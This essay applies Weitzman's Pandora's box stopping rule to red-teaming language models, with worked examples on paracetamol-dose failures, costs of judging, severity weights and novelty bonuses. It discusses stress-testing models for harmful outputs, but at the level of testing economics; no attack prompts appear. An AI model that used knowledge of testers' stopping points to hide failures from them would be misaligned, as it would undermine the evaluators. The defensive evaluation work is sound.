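# When to stop red-teaming: reservation-value stopping rules and the similarity between prompts

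## The decision an evaluator faces

Red-teaming a language model means searching for inputs that make it behave harmfully, so that its developers can fix the failures, or at least weigh them, before other people encounter them. The search has no natural end, because the possible inputs are endless and a model that has refused a thousand harmful requests may still comply with the next. Evaluators often stop because they have run a number of tests they fixed in advance, as Toby Pilditch observes in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), written at the UK AI Security Institute.

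Suppose an evaluator has sent 500 prompts to a new chat model, fifty on each of ten topics, and has found two failures. Both were wrong doses in answers to questions about medicines. The report is due at the end of the week, and the evaluator could write it now or spend the remaining days on more prompts. The overall failure rate of 0.4% sounds small, but the rate for medicines is 4%. It is also unclear which topics to test further. Another fifty questions about medicines might only turn up the same mistake, while another fifty on a topic with no failures so far might turn up nothing, or something worse than a wrong dose.

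### Prompts, responses and scores

The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one side played the enemy. Computer security testers adopted it, and AI testers borrowed it from them. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition leaves a lot unspecified. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six published exercises and found that the organisations differed in what they looked for, whom they hired to look, and how much they disclosed afterwards.

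A prompt space is the set of inputs an evaluator could try, together with a description of how they relate to each other. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a real one from the company Scale AI. Its testers use 1,849 prompts, all written by people, which they sort by eight kinds of attacker capability and twenty tactics for getting a model to cooperate. That makes 160 combinations, so an even spread would put about twelve prompts in each. A prompt family is a group of prompts that share a topic, framing or other attribute. The fifty questions about medicines are one example.

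A judge, which may be a person or another language model, then reads the model's response and gives it a harm score from 0 to 1. In *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), two judge models rate each response in ten categories of harm, such as violence, fraud and regulated advice, and the highest rating becomes the score. A response rated 0.1 for violence, 0.7 for regulated advice and 0 in every other category therefore scores 0.7. Petri, an open-source testing toolbox from the AI developer Anthropic, also uses a judge model, which rates transcripts of conversations conducted by another model on several scales from 0 to 1. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

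A count such as "two failures in 500" depends on the judge as well as the model. The evaluator also has to choose a cutoff for what counts as a failure, and the count can depend heavily on that choice. In *What Counts as Attack Success*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate a fixed set of responses from 1 to 5. The failure rate was 4.6% when they counted every rating of 3 or more as a failure, and 1.3% when they counted only the 5s.

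Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. The harm probability of a prompt is the chance that one sampled response to it is harmful. If that chance is 10%, a single try will miss the problem nine times out of ten. Unless the evaluator repeated them, some of the 498 prompts that produced no failure could still produce one on another try.

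### Why another test is not free

Language models now write many of the prompts, and this costs less than the rest of the testing. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, two complete runs cost $115.85 and took about 15.4 hours. Judging the responses accounted for between 54% and 72% of the cost, while generating the prompts cost a negligible amount. Another system, *AMT-X* (2026), spent about $0.067 on each attempted attack, of which 31% went to the prompt-writing model and the rest to the models under test. At that rate, trying each of the evaluator's 500 prompts once would cost around $34. Trying each one 20 times, to roughly estimate the harm probabilities, would cost $670.

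These sums are small for a company, and if they were the whole cost, there would be less reason to think hard about when to stop. But some tests cost far more. Pilditch notes that a single task in some benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out long jobs with software tools, can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computation. People also cost more, and evaluators still need them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that model judges work well for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliably in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the Microsoft team has had to call in experts.

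If a pharmacist who charges $80 an hour spends three minutes reading each answer about medicines, each test costs $4 in reading time, about sixty times the price of an automated attempt. Each day of testing before a release also leaves one less day to fix the problems found.

### Three maps of the same prompts

The evaluator would like to save tests by learning about many prompts from a few. That requires some way of saying which prompts are similar, and the usual ways disagree. Take three ordinary questions:

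1. How much paracetamol can I give an adult?
2. How much paracetamol can I give an infant?
3. What is the usual grown-up dose of paracetamol?

A pharmacist would give the adult dose for the first and third, but a much smaller dose for the second. A model that always gives the adult dose would therefore give a dangerous answer to the second.

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Counting in words, the adult and infant questions are one edit apart, even though only one of them is dangerous. The two questions about adults mean the same thing but are eight edits apart, since every word has to change. Edit distance still has uses, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests it for comparing the prompts that get past the safeguards of different versions of one model.

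Embeddings get closer to meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that produces it, called an encoder, is built so that texts with similar meaning end up close together. The common measure of closeness is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists u and v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and |u| is the length of u. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough for an example. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and their products add up to 24, so the distance between them is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04, which is very small. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products add up to 0, so the distance is 1. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measures how varied a set of attacks is by averaging this distance over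 all pairs of prompts. An encoder would probably put all three paracetamol questions near each other because they all ask about the dose of one drug, which helps with the two adult questions but not with the infant one.

The third approach is to describe each prompt by attributes chosen in advance. An attribute for the patient's age would group the two adult questions and separate the infant question, as a pharmacist would want, but only if the evaluator had thought of age. With "medicines" as the only label, all three fall into one family. Attributes can also be matters of degree. Munshi and colleagues have a language model rate each prompt from 0 to 1 for how indirectly it makes its request and how much authority the writer claims, and they plot the results on a 25-by-25 grid.

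Which map to prefer is partly unsettled. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a method for generating test prompts, measures variety mainly by word overlap, which is related to edit distance, and adds embedding distances because they capture something different. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that prompts with widely spread embeddings may still share an attack style or target the same kind of harm. A shared topic doesn't guarantee similarity either. Oathout and colleagues point out that an explanation of how ransomware works has the same topic as working ransomware, but only the working ransomware can lock a hospital's files.

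### What the testing is for

Whether 500 prompts are enough depends on what the evaluator wants from them. People who commission red-teaming often leave this vague. Feffer and colleagues list it among the questions to settle before testing begins.

The evaluator may want to find the single worst failure. A developer has this aim if it will hold back a release when the model does anything bad enough. If the worse of the two wrong doses scored 0.7, the evaluator gains nothing by finding another 0.7 and gains 0.2 by finding a 0.9. The value of further testing therefore depends on the chance that some untested prompt beats the highest score so far. A failure that scores 1.0 ends the search, however many other failures remain.

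A team that is going to repair the model instead needs to find many different failures. A wrong dose for infants and a leaked home address are two problems to fix, whereas five wrong doses may be one. To count different failures, the evaluator has to decide what makes them different, which again means choosing a map. Munshi and colleagues count the grid cells in which they found a score above 0.5, and report that number separately from the highest score. Testers who are short of time tend to find less variety. Feffer and colleagues describe exercises in which people with a time limit kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there.

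An evaluator may also want to claim that few failures remain. A regulator or a customer may care about this more than about any particular failure, but of these aims it is the hardest to achieve by searching for failures. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability*, distinguish software testing that looks for defects to remove from testing that measures how reliable a program already is. Measuring reliability depends on drawing tests at random from the way people actually use the program, and methods for finding defects tend to ignore that usage. Our evaluator chose fifty prompts on each of ten topics, so the 0.4% is the failure rate for that selection. The rate in real use may differ, because users may ask about medicines far more often, or hardly ever.

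A claim of this sort needs an estimate of the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input, drawn in the same way as the tests, reveals a failure not yet seen. Even a good estimate does not prove that no failures remain. According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does.

### Two reasons to stop

An evaluator can stop because there seems to be little left to find. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for testing self-driving software in simulation, has a rule of this type that does not take prices into account. The rule allows testing to end when recent runs have added almost no new coverage and revealed almost no new kinds of failure, and the estimated failure rate has become precise.

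The other reason to stop is that the remaining faults cost too much to find. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to image classifiers. Testing stops when the chance that the next test finds a fault drops below the cost of the test divided by the value of finding a fault. If a test costs $1 and finding a fault is worth $20, testing stops when the next test has less than a 1 in 20 chance of finding one.

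The second reason has quite different implications for different topics among the 500 prompts. A pharmacist's reading costs $4 a test, and 4% of the tests about medicines fail, so each further failure there would cost about $100 to find. Nobody knows the failure rate on the nine topics where no failures have been found. If it is one in a thousand and reading those tests also costs $4 each, each failure would cost $4,000 to find. Whether that is too much depends on how much harm the failure would do.

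Either reason can easily hold without the other. An automated search at seven cents an attempt may be worth continuing when there is little left to find. A search that needs a pharmacist may have to stop even though everyone involved expects more failures, and the evaluator then has good grounds for stopping but none for saying that few failures remain.

Economists have a well-developed theory of when to stop a search that costs money. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) derives the best rule for when to stop paying to inspect options of unknown value, each with its own odds and its own fee. Red-teaming has a similar structure, with prompts as the options, the cost of a test as the fee, and the harm score as the value. But Weitzman assumes that the searcher knows the odds beforehand and that inspecting one option gives no information about the others. An evaluator seldom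 knows the odds and has good reason to think that prompts are related.

Similarity between prompts could help the evaluator decide. Smoothness is the assumption that similar prompts produce similar outcomes. If it holds, two wrong doses raise the estimated chance of failure on untested questions about medicines, fifty clean answers on another topic lower it for that topic, and the evaluator can leave thousands of prompts untested with some justification. If it doesn't hold, a correct answer about adults is poor evidence about infants, and an evaluator who relies on it will stop too early. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether a rule from search economics can set the stopping point for red-teaming a language model, and whether prompts that are similar on any of these maps have outcomes similar enough to justify relying on that similarity.

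## Computing when to stop if prompts are unrelated

Weitzman described his problem through a story about Pandora, who faces several closed boxes, each with a reward inside and a fee to open it. She knows each box's fee and the odds of the rewards it might hold, and the rewards are independent of each other. She opens boxes one at a time, in any order, and stops when she likes. She keeps only the best reward she has found but pays the fee for every box she opens. She wants to maximize the average value of the best reward minus the total fees.

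For an evaluator, a box is a prompt or a batch of tests, and the reward is the value of finding the failure inside. Fees and rewards have to be in the same units. To compare a harm score of 0.7 with $4 of a pharmacist's time, an evaluator must first decide how many dollars a harm score of 1 is worth. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024), which uses Weitzman's rule to search for the best settings of expensive systems, includes this exchange rate as a separate factor in its equation. From here on, the severity of a failure means the value of finding it, in the units of the test's cost.

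In principle, Pandora could work out the best plan backwards, starting from every situation in which one box remains. But she would have to consider every possible set of closed boxes together with every possible best find so far, and twenty boxes give more than a million sets. Weitzman showed that she needs only one number per box.

### The reservation value

Suppose one box remains, opening it costs c, and the evaluator already has a find worth y. If the box's value v turns out to be above y, the evaluator gains v − y, and otherwise nothing. The average gain is the expected improvement over y, and opening the box makes sense only if this is more than c. The larger y is, the less room there is for improvement, so at one particular value of y the expected improvement exactly equals the cost. That value is the reservation value r:

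E[max(v − r, 0)] = c

Here E is the average over everything the box might contain. Weitzman's rule is to open the closed box with the highest r, and to stop when the best value found so far is at least as large as the r of every box still closed.

The equation for r contains only the box's own odds and fee, and it compares stopping now with opening this one box and then stopping. The evaluator can ignore everything that might happen later in the search and still get the best possible plan.

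Many red-teaming results are close to yes or no. Say that a test finds a failure of severity s with probability p, and otherwise finds nothing. If r lies between 0 and s, only a failure improves on it, so the expected improvement is p(s − r). Setting this equal to c gives

r = s − c/p

This holds when ps is at least c. If ps is smaller than c, r has to be negative, and then even an empty box (worth 0) improves on it. The expected improvement becomes p(s − r) + (1 − p)(0 − r), which simplifies to ps − r, so

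r = ps − c

If an evaluator has found nothing, their best find so far counts as 0, so they never open a box whose reservation value r is negative. *AdaStop* uses the same condition for yes-or-no tests.

The quantity c/p is the average cost of finding one failure by repeating tests of the same kind. For the questions about medicines, it was $100. So r is the failure's value minus the average cost of finding it. Weitzman gives the same interpretation in general terms, describing r as the average profit from searching an endless supply of identical boxes.

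### Three families

Take three prompt families, each with one prompt left to try, and let every test cost 1.

| Family | Severity s | Probability p | Average profit from one test, ps − c | Reservation value r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.05 | 4 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 0.2 | 7 | 35 |
| C | 100 | 0.008 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Under the rule the evaluator tests A first. A failure there is worth 100, which is more than B's 35, so the search ends. If A turns up nothing, which happens 95% of the time, the evaluator tests B and then stops whatever the result, because C's reservation value is below 0. The average profit is

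(0.05 × 100 − 1) + 0.95 × (0.2 × 40 − 1) = 4 + 6.65 = 10.65

Starting with A is best, even though one test of A earns 4 on average and one test of B earns 7. A find of 40 in B is below A's reservation value of 80, so an evaluator who starts with B should still test A. That evaluator always runs both tests and earns 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 10.60 on average. Starting with A earns 0.05 more, because it saves the cost of the second test in the 5% of cases where A produces a failure. Starting with B and stopping at a find of 40 earns only 10.20.

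A gap of 0.05 hardly justifies the calculation, but the gap is larger in Weitzman's own example, which *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) retells without his delays and interest rates. A firm can develop alpha, a technology that costs 15 and will save it either 55 or 100 with equal probability, or omega, which costs 20 and will save it 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Alpha costs less, saves more on average and always saves something. Yet its reservation value is 70 and omega's is 140, and starting with omega earns 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha.

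Alpha's guaranteed 55 does not affect its place in the order. It could be 0 or 69 and r would still be 70, because only outcomes above r enter the equation. The mild failures that a prompt family reliably produces therefore don't move it earlier in the testing order. Weitzman concluded that options with a small chance of a large reward should generally come early, even if Pandora is unlikely to end up keeping what she finds in them.

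Real families contain many prompts. If every prompt in A has the same chance of producing a failure, the evaluator keeps testing A until a failure appears or the prompts run out. With an unlimited supply, finding the first failure takes 20 tests on average, at a cost of 20. The failure is worth 100, so the average profit is 80. With only fifty prompts, there is a 7.7% chance that none of them produces a failure, and the average profit from A falls to about 74.

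### Why no other plan does better

Weitzman's proof compares plans that open the same two boxes in different orders, and takes several pages of algebra. *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* (Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl, 2016), a paper on auctions, gives a much shorter argument.

Suppose an investor pays the cost c of opening a box and, if the evaluator ends up keeping that box, takes whatever part of its value v is above r. If the evaluator always keeps an opened box worth more than r, the investor receives E[max(v − r, 0)] on average. This equals c by the definition of r, so the deal is fair. The evaluator pays nothing and gets the smaller of v and r from a box it keeps. This amount, min(v, r), is the box's capped value.

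Now take any plan at all, with no investor. Sometimes the plan may open a box, find more than r in it, and then keep something better from another box. The evaluator has then paid for a chance at the part above r and thrown it away. No plan can gain from doing this, so on average a plan earns at most the capped value of the box it ends with. Since it ends with only one box, it can't earn more than the largest capped value on offer:

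average profit of any plan ≤ E[largest min(v, r) among all boxes, or 0]

The 0 stands for testing nothing. The argument relies on independence, because the evaluator must decide whether to open a box knowing only its odds.

Weitzman's rule reaches this ceiling. When an opened box is worth more than its r, no closed box has a higher r, so the search stops and the evaluator keeps the find, including all the value above r. The box the evaluator keeps also has the largest capped value. The capped value of a box that stays closed can't exceed its own r, which is no higher than the best find or the r of the box that find came from. A box opened earlier and passed over held too little to end the search, so its capped value is no larger either.

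The example confirms this. A's capped value is 80 with probability 0.05, B's is 35 with probability 0.2, and C's is always −0.2. The average of the largest is

0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 35 = 10.65

which is what the rule earned. The loss from starting with B shows up here too. In 1% of cases both tests find a failure, the evaluator keeps the 100, and the 5 by which B's 40 exceeds its reservation value goes to waste. One per cent of 5 is 0.05.

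### Rare catastrophes

The evaluator never tests C, although a failure there is as severe as one in A, because finding one would take 125 tests on average, at a total cost of 125, and is worth only 100. The rule excludes any family whose severity is below c/p, the expected cost of finding a failure. This would be an uncomfortable reason to skip C if its failures were answers that could help someone kill people.

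Anyone uncomfortable with skipping C should mostly question its assigned severity of 100. C is worth testing if its severity is above 125. Above 160 it comes before B, and above 205 it comes before A. At 1,000 its reservation value is 875, well above those of A and B. The rule has no bias against rare events. Kleinberg and colleagues describe "black swans", rewards of size M that each box contains with probability 1/M. If M is 10,000 and each box costs 0.5 to open, a searcher with enough boxes opens 10,000 of them on average, nearly all empty. The search costs 5,000 on average and finds a reward of 10,000, for an average net gain of 5,000.

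So the decision depends on the severity that the evaluator enters, and ordinary scoring scales tend to make it too small. A harm score can't go above 1, so if a wrong dose scores 0.7, the worst thing a model could do counts for only about 1.4 times as much. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, have judge models grade harmful answers as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They designed the weights for comparing models, not for deciding when to stop. An evaluator who used them to decide when to stop, and valued a low-severity find at 40, would have to value a high-severity find at 120. A find in C must be worth 125 to justify opening it, so C would stay closed however severe the harms in the highest grade were.

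An evaluator can also enter a severity that is far too high. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. With a severity of $1 billion and tests at $4 each, a family is worth testing if the chance of a failure is more than 4 in a billion. Hardly any family would fall below that, so the evaluator would almost never stop. This severity is too high because finding a dangerous prompt saves, on average, only $1 billion multiplied by the chance that someone would otherwise have caused the damage and that the repair prevents it. If this chance is 1 in 10,000, the find is worth $100,000 and the threshold rises to 1 in 25,000. The 1 in 10,000 is a guess, and if it is off by a factor of ten, so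 is the threshold.

Weitzman ran into this problem thirty years later in his work on climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that experience can't precisely determine the odds of extreme disasters, and that the results of a cost-benefit analysis then depend critically on a value for the catastrophe that the analyst has to supply from outside. C also has to come from outside the rule, which correctly computes the consequences of a given severity and probability but can't be used to choose either.

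Part of the problem does come from the rule, which maximises an average. Many people would pay more than the average loss to be protected from a catastrophe, and an evaluator who shares this preference has to express it by raising s. Making Pandora risk-averse would instead lead to fewer tests of families like C, because the rare event here is a prize for the searcher and, as Weitzman observes, a risk-averse searcher moves toward boxes with less spread-out rewards.

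### What the evaluator has to assume

The optimality proof assumes the evaluator knows the odds, which are hard to learn for rare failures. If p for family C were 0.012 instead of 0.008, its reservation value would be about 17 and the family would be worth testing. Telling these two rates apart takes a lot of data. A hundred tests would find no failures 45% of the time at the lower rate and 30% of the time at the higher one, so that result would hardly help. The tests would also cost 100, as much as the failure is worth.

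Mistaken odds for a single box can add only a limited loss. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) proves a bound for the version of the problem in which the searcher wants a low price, and the bound also holds here. Each box's gap is the difference between its real fee and the fee at which the mistaken reservation value would have been correct. The total loss is at most the sum of these gaps. If the evaluator uses 0.012 for C when the true value is 0.008, the gap is 0.33, a third of the fee for one test, but with a thousand such prompts the bound grows to 333.

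The evaluator could also learn the odds during the search. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each response that a language model gives to a prompt as a box, and aims to get a good answer from few responses. Its method stops when the best response so far beats a deliberately high estimate of r, which it revises after every response. The method matched the quality of taking the best of a fixed number of responses while generating 15–35% fewer. However, the theory requires knowing the general shape of the distribution. In the paper's worked case, the exponential distribution, the average score determines how likely an extreme score is. Harm scores may not behave like this, because a model could give thousands of harmless answers, with an average near 0, and still have a rare catastrophic one.

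Other approaches require less prior knowledge but have their own drawbacks. In *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), the searcher doesn't know the odds and plans for the worst case. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives a method that learns by repeating the same search many times, and its average loss per round shrinks toward zero. Testing successive releases of a model is similar, except that each release changes the odds.

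Independence is the assumption evaluators are least likely to believe. Suppose forty tests of family A have found nothing. If each prompt has a 5% chance of finding something, this happens about 13% of the time, and most people would begin to suspect that the true chance is lower. Under Weitzman's assumptions, the forty-first prompt still has a 5% chance and a reservation value of 80, so the evaluator goes on testing. Weitzman said that if boxes were correlated, the best strategy could be very complicated.

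The evaluator must also see exactly what is in the box. When Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses, the share counted as failures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the authors had labelled 48 of the responses as real failures, and the judges disagreed about 39 of them. A judge that misses failures lowers the effective p. One classifier missed 21 of the 48, and a miss rate like that would lower A's reservation value from 80 to about 64. False alarms are worse for a stopping rule because a single one can end the search. A simple check for refusal phrases flagged 68 responses, of which 27 were not failures by the author's labels. An evaluator who stopped at the first flag would have stopped at a false alarm about 40% of the time. Having a person confirm a flagged failure before the search ends would avoid most of these mistaken stops, and it adds work only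 when a response is flagged.

A deadline can limit how many tests the evaluator runs. Weitzman lets Pandora open as many boxes as are worth their fees, and he points out that his rule can fail if she may open only some of them. With time for one test, the evaluator in the example should choose B, which earns 7, over A, which earns 4, although the rule ranks A first. Xie and colleagues prove that if the limit applies to average spending, the rule becomes optimal again once the evaluator multiplies all costs by a suitable factor. A tighter budget needs a larger factor. At a factor of 4, A and B both have reservation values of 20, and at larger factors B comes first. Their result does not cover a hard limit, such as a report due on Friday.

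Weitzman also requires Pandora to open a box before she can take it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2014) drops this requirement, which can change both the best order for opening boxes and the stopping point. Developers sometimes have a similar option, because they can make a model refuse all questions on a topic without first testing its answers. This saves the cost of the tests but also deprives users of the good answers.

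Finally, the rule counts only the most valuable find, which leads to odd advice for the evaluator who found two wrong doses. Suppose the worse of them was worth $1,000 to find, and no failure about medicines would be worth more. Another test there has a reservation value of $1,000 − $100 = $900, less than the $1,000 the evaluator already has. Under the rule, the evaluator therefore stops testing medicines, the only topic where the model has failed. If each of the nine clean topics has failures worth $10,000 at a rate of one in a thousand, a test there has a reservation value of $10,000 − $4,000 = $6,000, so the evaluator should test those next. This is good advice for a developer who will hold back a release over its single worst failure. A team that has to repair every wrong dose needs a different payoff, and Olszewski and Weber (2015), in *A more general Pandora's rule?*, work out which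 payoffs keep a version of the rule optimal.

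## Choosing what counts as a test and as a find

Weitzman's rule starts from a list of boxes, each with a fee, odds and a reward. An evaluator has to draw up that list and can usually do so in more than one reasonable way.

### One response, one prompt or a whole family

A single response is the smallest possible box, but it is a poor test of a prompt. If a prompt has a harm probability of 1%, a single response will be harmless 99% of the time. Yet if 10,000 users later send the same prompt, about 100 of them will get a harmful answer. The chance that n responses are all harmless is 0.99ⁿ, so the evaluator needs 299 responses for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, and about 3,000 if the harm probability is 0.1%.

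Making each box a prompt with 300 responses, as this might suggest, can be expensive because an evaluator who commits to all 300 in advance can't stop early. Suppose it costs 7 cents to generate and judge each response, and finding the failure is worth $20.

| Responses per box | Cost | Chance of a failure | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.07 | 1% | $13.00 |
| 50 | $3.50 | 39.5% | $11.14 |
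| 300 | $21.00 | 95.1% | −$1.98 |

The same 300 responses are worth buying one at a time but not all at once, because an evaluator who buys them singly can stop at the first failure, which takes 100 responses and costs $7 on average. Batches still make sense when nobody can stop the job partway, for example because it runs overnight, and batches of 50 are only slightly worse than buying singly.

Weitzman's assumptions fit repeated responses to the same prompt better than they fit responses to different prompts. The model generates each response without seeing the others, so if the evaluator knows the prompt's harm probability, one result doesn't change the odds of the next. Across different prompts it can, because a model that gives a wrong dose for one drug is more likely to give a wrong dose for a similar drug.

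In practice the evaluator has to estimate the harm probability during testing, as Kalayci and colleagues' method does for answer quality. Their method fits a curve to the better half of the scores so far, uses it to estimate the prompt's 99th percentile, and gives full value to any response at that level. They tested it on 200 prompts with four models and two scoring models, drawing 960 responses for each combination. The method saved the most responses when they demanded the best answers.

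This benchmark works for finding good answers, since every prompt has a best 1% of responses, but not for finding failures. If a prompt has a 0.5% chance of producing a harmful response, the response at the 99th percentile of harm is still harmless, and a method that gives that response full value could stop before any failure appears. An evaluator would have to replace the percentile with a fixed harm score.

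For a fixed number of responses, trying different prompts once each is also at least as likely to find a failure in a family as sampling one prompt repeatedly. Suppose 1% of the prompts in a family always fail and the rest never do. Three hundred responses to one randomly chosen prompt find a failure 1% of the time, while one response to each of 300 randomly chosen prompts finds one 95% of the time. If every prompt instead fails 1% of the time, both plans have the same chance of finding a failure. In general, if p is a prompt's failure rate, the chance that n responses to one random prompt include no failure is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over the family. For n random prompts tried once each, it is (1 − average p)ⁿ, which is never larger. Repeats are worthwhile when many users will send that exact prompt, or when good prompts take a lot of work to write.

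It makes sense to treat a whole family as one box when much of the cost comes from starting on it. Suppose the pharmacist will only come in for half a day, which costs $320 and is enough time to read 80 answers. At a 4% failure rate, there is a 96% chance that at least one of those answers contains a wrong dose. If finding a wrong dose is worth $1,000, the reservation value is about $667, compared with $900 when the evaluator can buy the pharmacist's time three minutes at a time.

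The evaluator should report which kind of box the results refer to, because failure rates for different kinds are not comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of prompts and a rival on 31%. The 89% was based on the worst of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 31% on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 will include at least one harmful response 98% of the time.

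### The worst failure or many different ones

A team that wants to repair many failures needs a payoff that rewards more than the best find. Olszewski and Weber define a more general reservation value for such payoffs. A box's reservation value is the smallest extra find that would make the evaluator willing to stop now rather than open that box and then stop. The evaluator recalculates this value after every find because it depends on what they already have.

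They prove that the resulting rule is optimal for all costs and odds only if the payoff counts the best find in full and adds, for every other find, an amount that depends only on that find's own value. The proof assumes some mild conditions, such as that the order of the finds doesn't matter. An evaluator could, for example, count the worst failure in full and every other failure at 20%. For the evaluator who already has a wrong dose worth $1,000, another one like it would then be worth $200. Finding it costs $100, so the evaluator should keep testing medicines until the prompts run out. At 5%, it would be worth $50, and the evaluator should stop. The break-even share is 10%, so the evaluator only needs to know whether a repeat is worth more than a tenth of the first.

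For other payoffs, the rule fails for some costs and odds but can still work in useful special cases. In one of these, every test finds either nothing or a failure, all failures are equally severe, and each additional one is worth less than the last. The evaluator then tests in order of c/p, cheapest failures first, and stops when

c/p ≥ value of one more failure

Suppose the first failure is worth $1,000, the second $400, the third $150 and the fourth $60. An evaluator who has found two and can find more for $100 each should look for a third and then stop. If the only remaining prompts were on a topic where failures cost $250 each to find, the evaluator should stop at two.

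This requires each find to be a separate failure whose probability doesn't depend on earlier finds. Wrong doses may not meet this requirement. If the model gives everyone the adult dose, the next ten wrong answers come from the same fault, and the chance of finding a *new* fault is lower than 4%.

One way to avoid counting the same fault twice is to reward finds for being different from earlier ones. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tried this with people in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two experiments, with 521 and 554 participants from an online panel. Each participant held three chats with a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and tried to make it produce harassing messages. An automated tool scored every reply from 0 to 1 for harassment. The control group earned a bonus proportional to this score. For the treatment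 group, the experimenters multiplied the bonus by a novelty score, based on the distance between the reply's embedding and the nearest earlier one. The novelty score ranged from 0 to 1 in the first experiment, so it could only lower the bonus, and from 1 to 2 in the second, so it could only raise it.

The researchers expected the novelty bonus to raise the average product of harassment and novelty, but the control group scored higher in both experiments (p = 0.025 and 0.037). These p-values come from one-sided tests in the opposite direction to their prediction. Two-sided tests would give roughly 0.05 and 0.07, so the evidence that the bonus lowered the score is weak. Participants who were paid for novelty got less harassment out of the model, and the best replies they got were hardly more novel, though their own messages became slightly more varied.

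In the first experiment, the group offered a novelty bonus produced more novel harassment per euro, partly because the payment formula gave them less money. In the second, they produced less per euro. But among replies above a minimum harassment score, theirs were more novel in both experiments. Rehse and colleagues suggest having people look for new areas first, then for harmful replies within them. An evaluator could also pay for novelty only when a reply counts as a failure.

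Olszewski and Weber's results don't cover this kind of novelty score either, because their payoffs depend on how valuable the finds are, while novelty depends on which finds they are and how similar they are to each other.

### Blocking a family without testing it

Blocking a prompt family without testing it corresponds to taking a box without opening it, which Doval's version of the problem allows. The value of a box is now the harm that blocking the family prevents minus the value of the good answers that users lose, and testing the family reveals that value.

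Each box then needs a second number, which Doval calls the backup value, b. It is the best find so far at which the searcher would be indifferent between opening the box and taking it unopened:

E[max(b − v, 0)] = c

The left side is the average loss that opening the box would prevent by revealing that the box is worse than what the searcher already has. When one box remains and b is below r, the searcher takes that box unopened if the best find so far is below b, opens it if the best find is between b and r, and keeps the best find if it is above r.

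The numbers in Doval's main example, about a student choosing between two schools, also work for a developer who has time to build one filter before a release. Blocking family A is worth $1,000, $2,000 or $5,000, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Blocking family B is worth $3,000 or nothing, with equal probability. Testing either family costs $250. A's reservation value is $4,000 and its backup value is $2,000, while B's are $2,500 and $500.

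If the developer can block a family only after testing it, Weitzman's rule applies. The developer tests A, stops if A is worth $5,000, and otherwise tests B. This earns $2,562.50 on average.

If the developer may also block without testing, it is better to reverse the order and test B first. If B is worth nothing, the developer stops and blocks A untested, since A is always worth something. If B is worth $3,000, the developer tests A too, in case it is worth $5,000. This plan earns $2,625 on average and reduces the average number of tests from 1.75 to 1.5. Under Weitzman's rule a high value ends the search, but here a high value for B leads to another test.

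The calculation gets much harder with more boxes. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) describes an example of Doval's with three boxes in which the contents of one determine which of the other two to open next, so no fixed ranking can be optimal. Fu, Li and Liu proved in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) that finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. They also showed how to get as close to the best plan as one likes in reasonable time. Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues use a simpler compromise in *Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (2026) to decide which AI model should answer a query. They set aside one box that they might take unopened and apply Weitzman's rule to the others. Doval also identifies cases where Weitzman's order is still optimal and only the stopping point changes, such as when all boxes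 have the same fee and the same two possible values and differ only in the odds.

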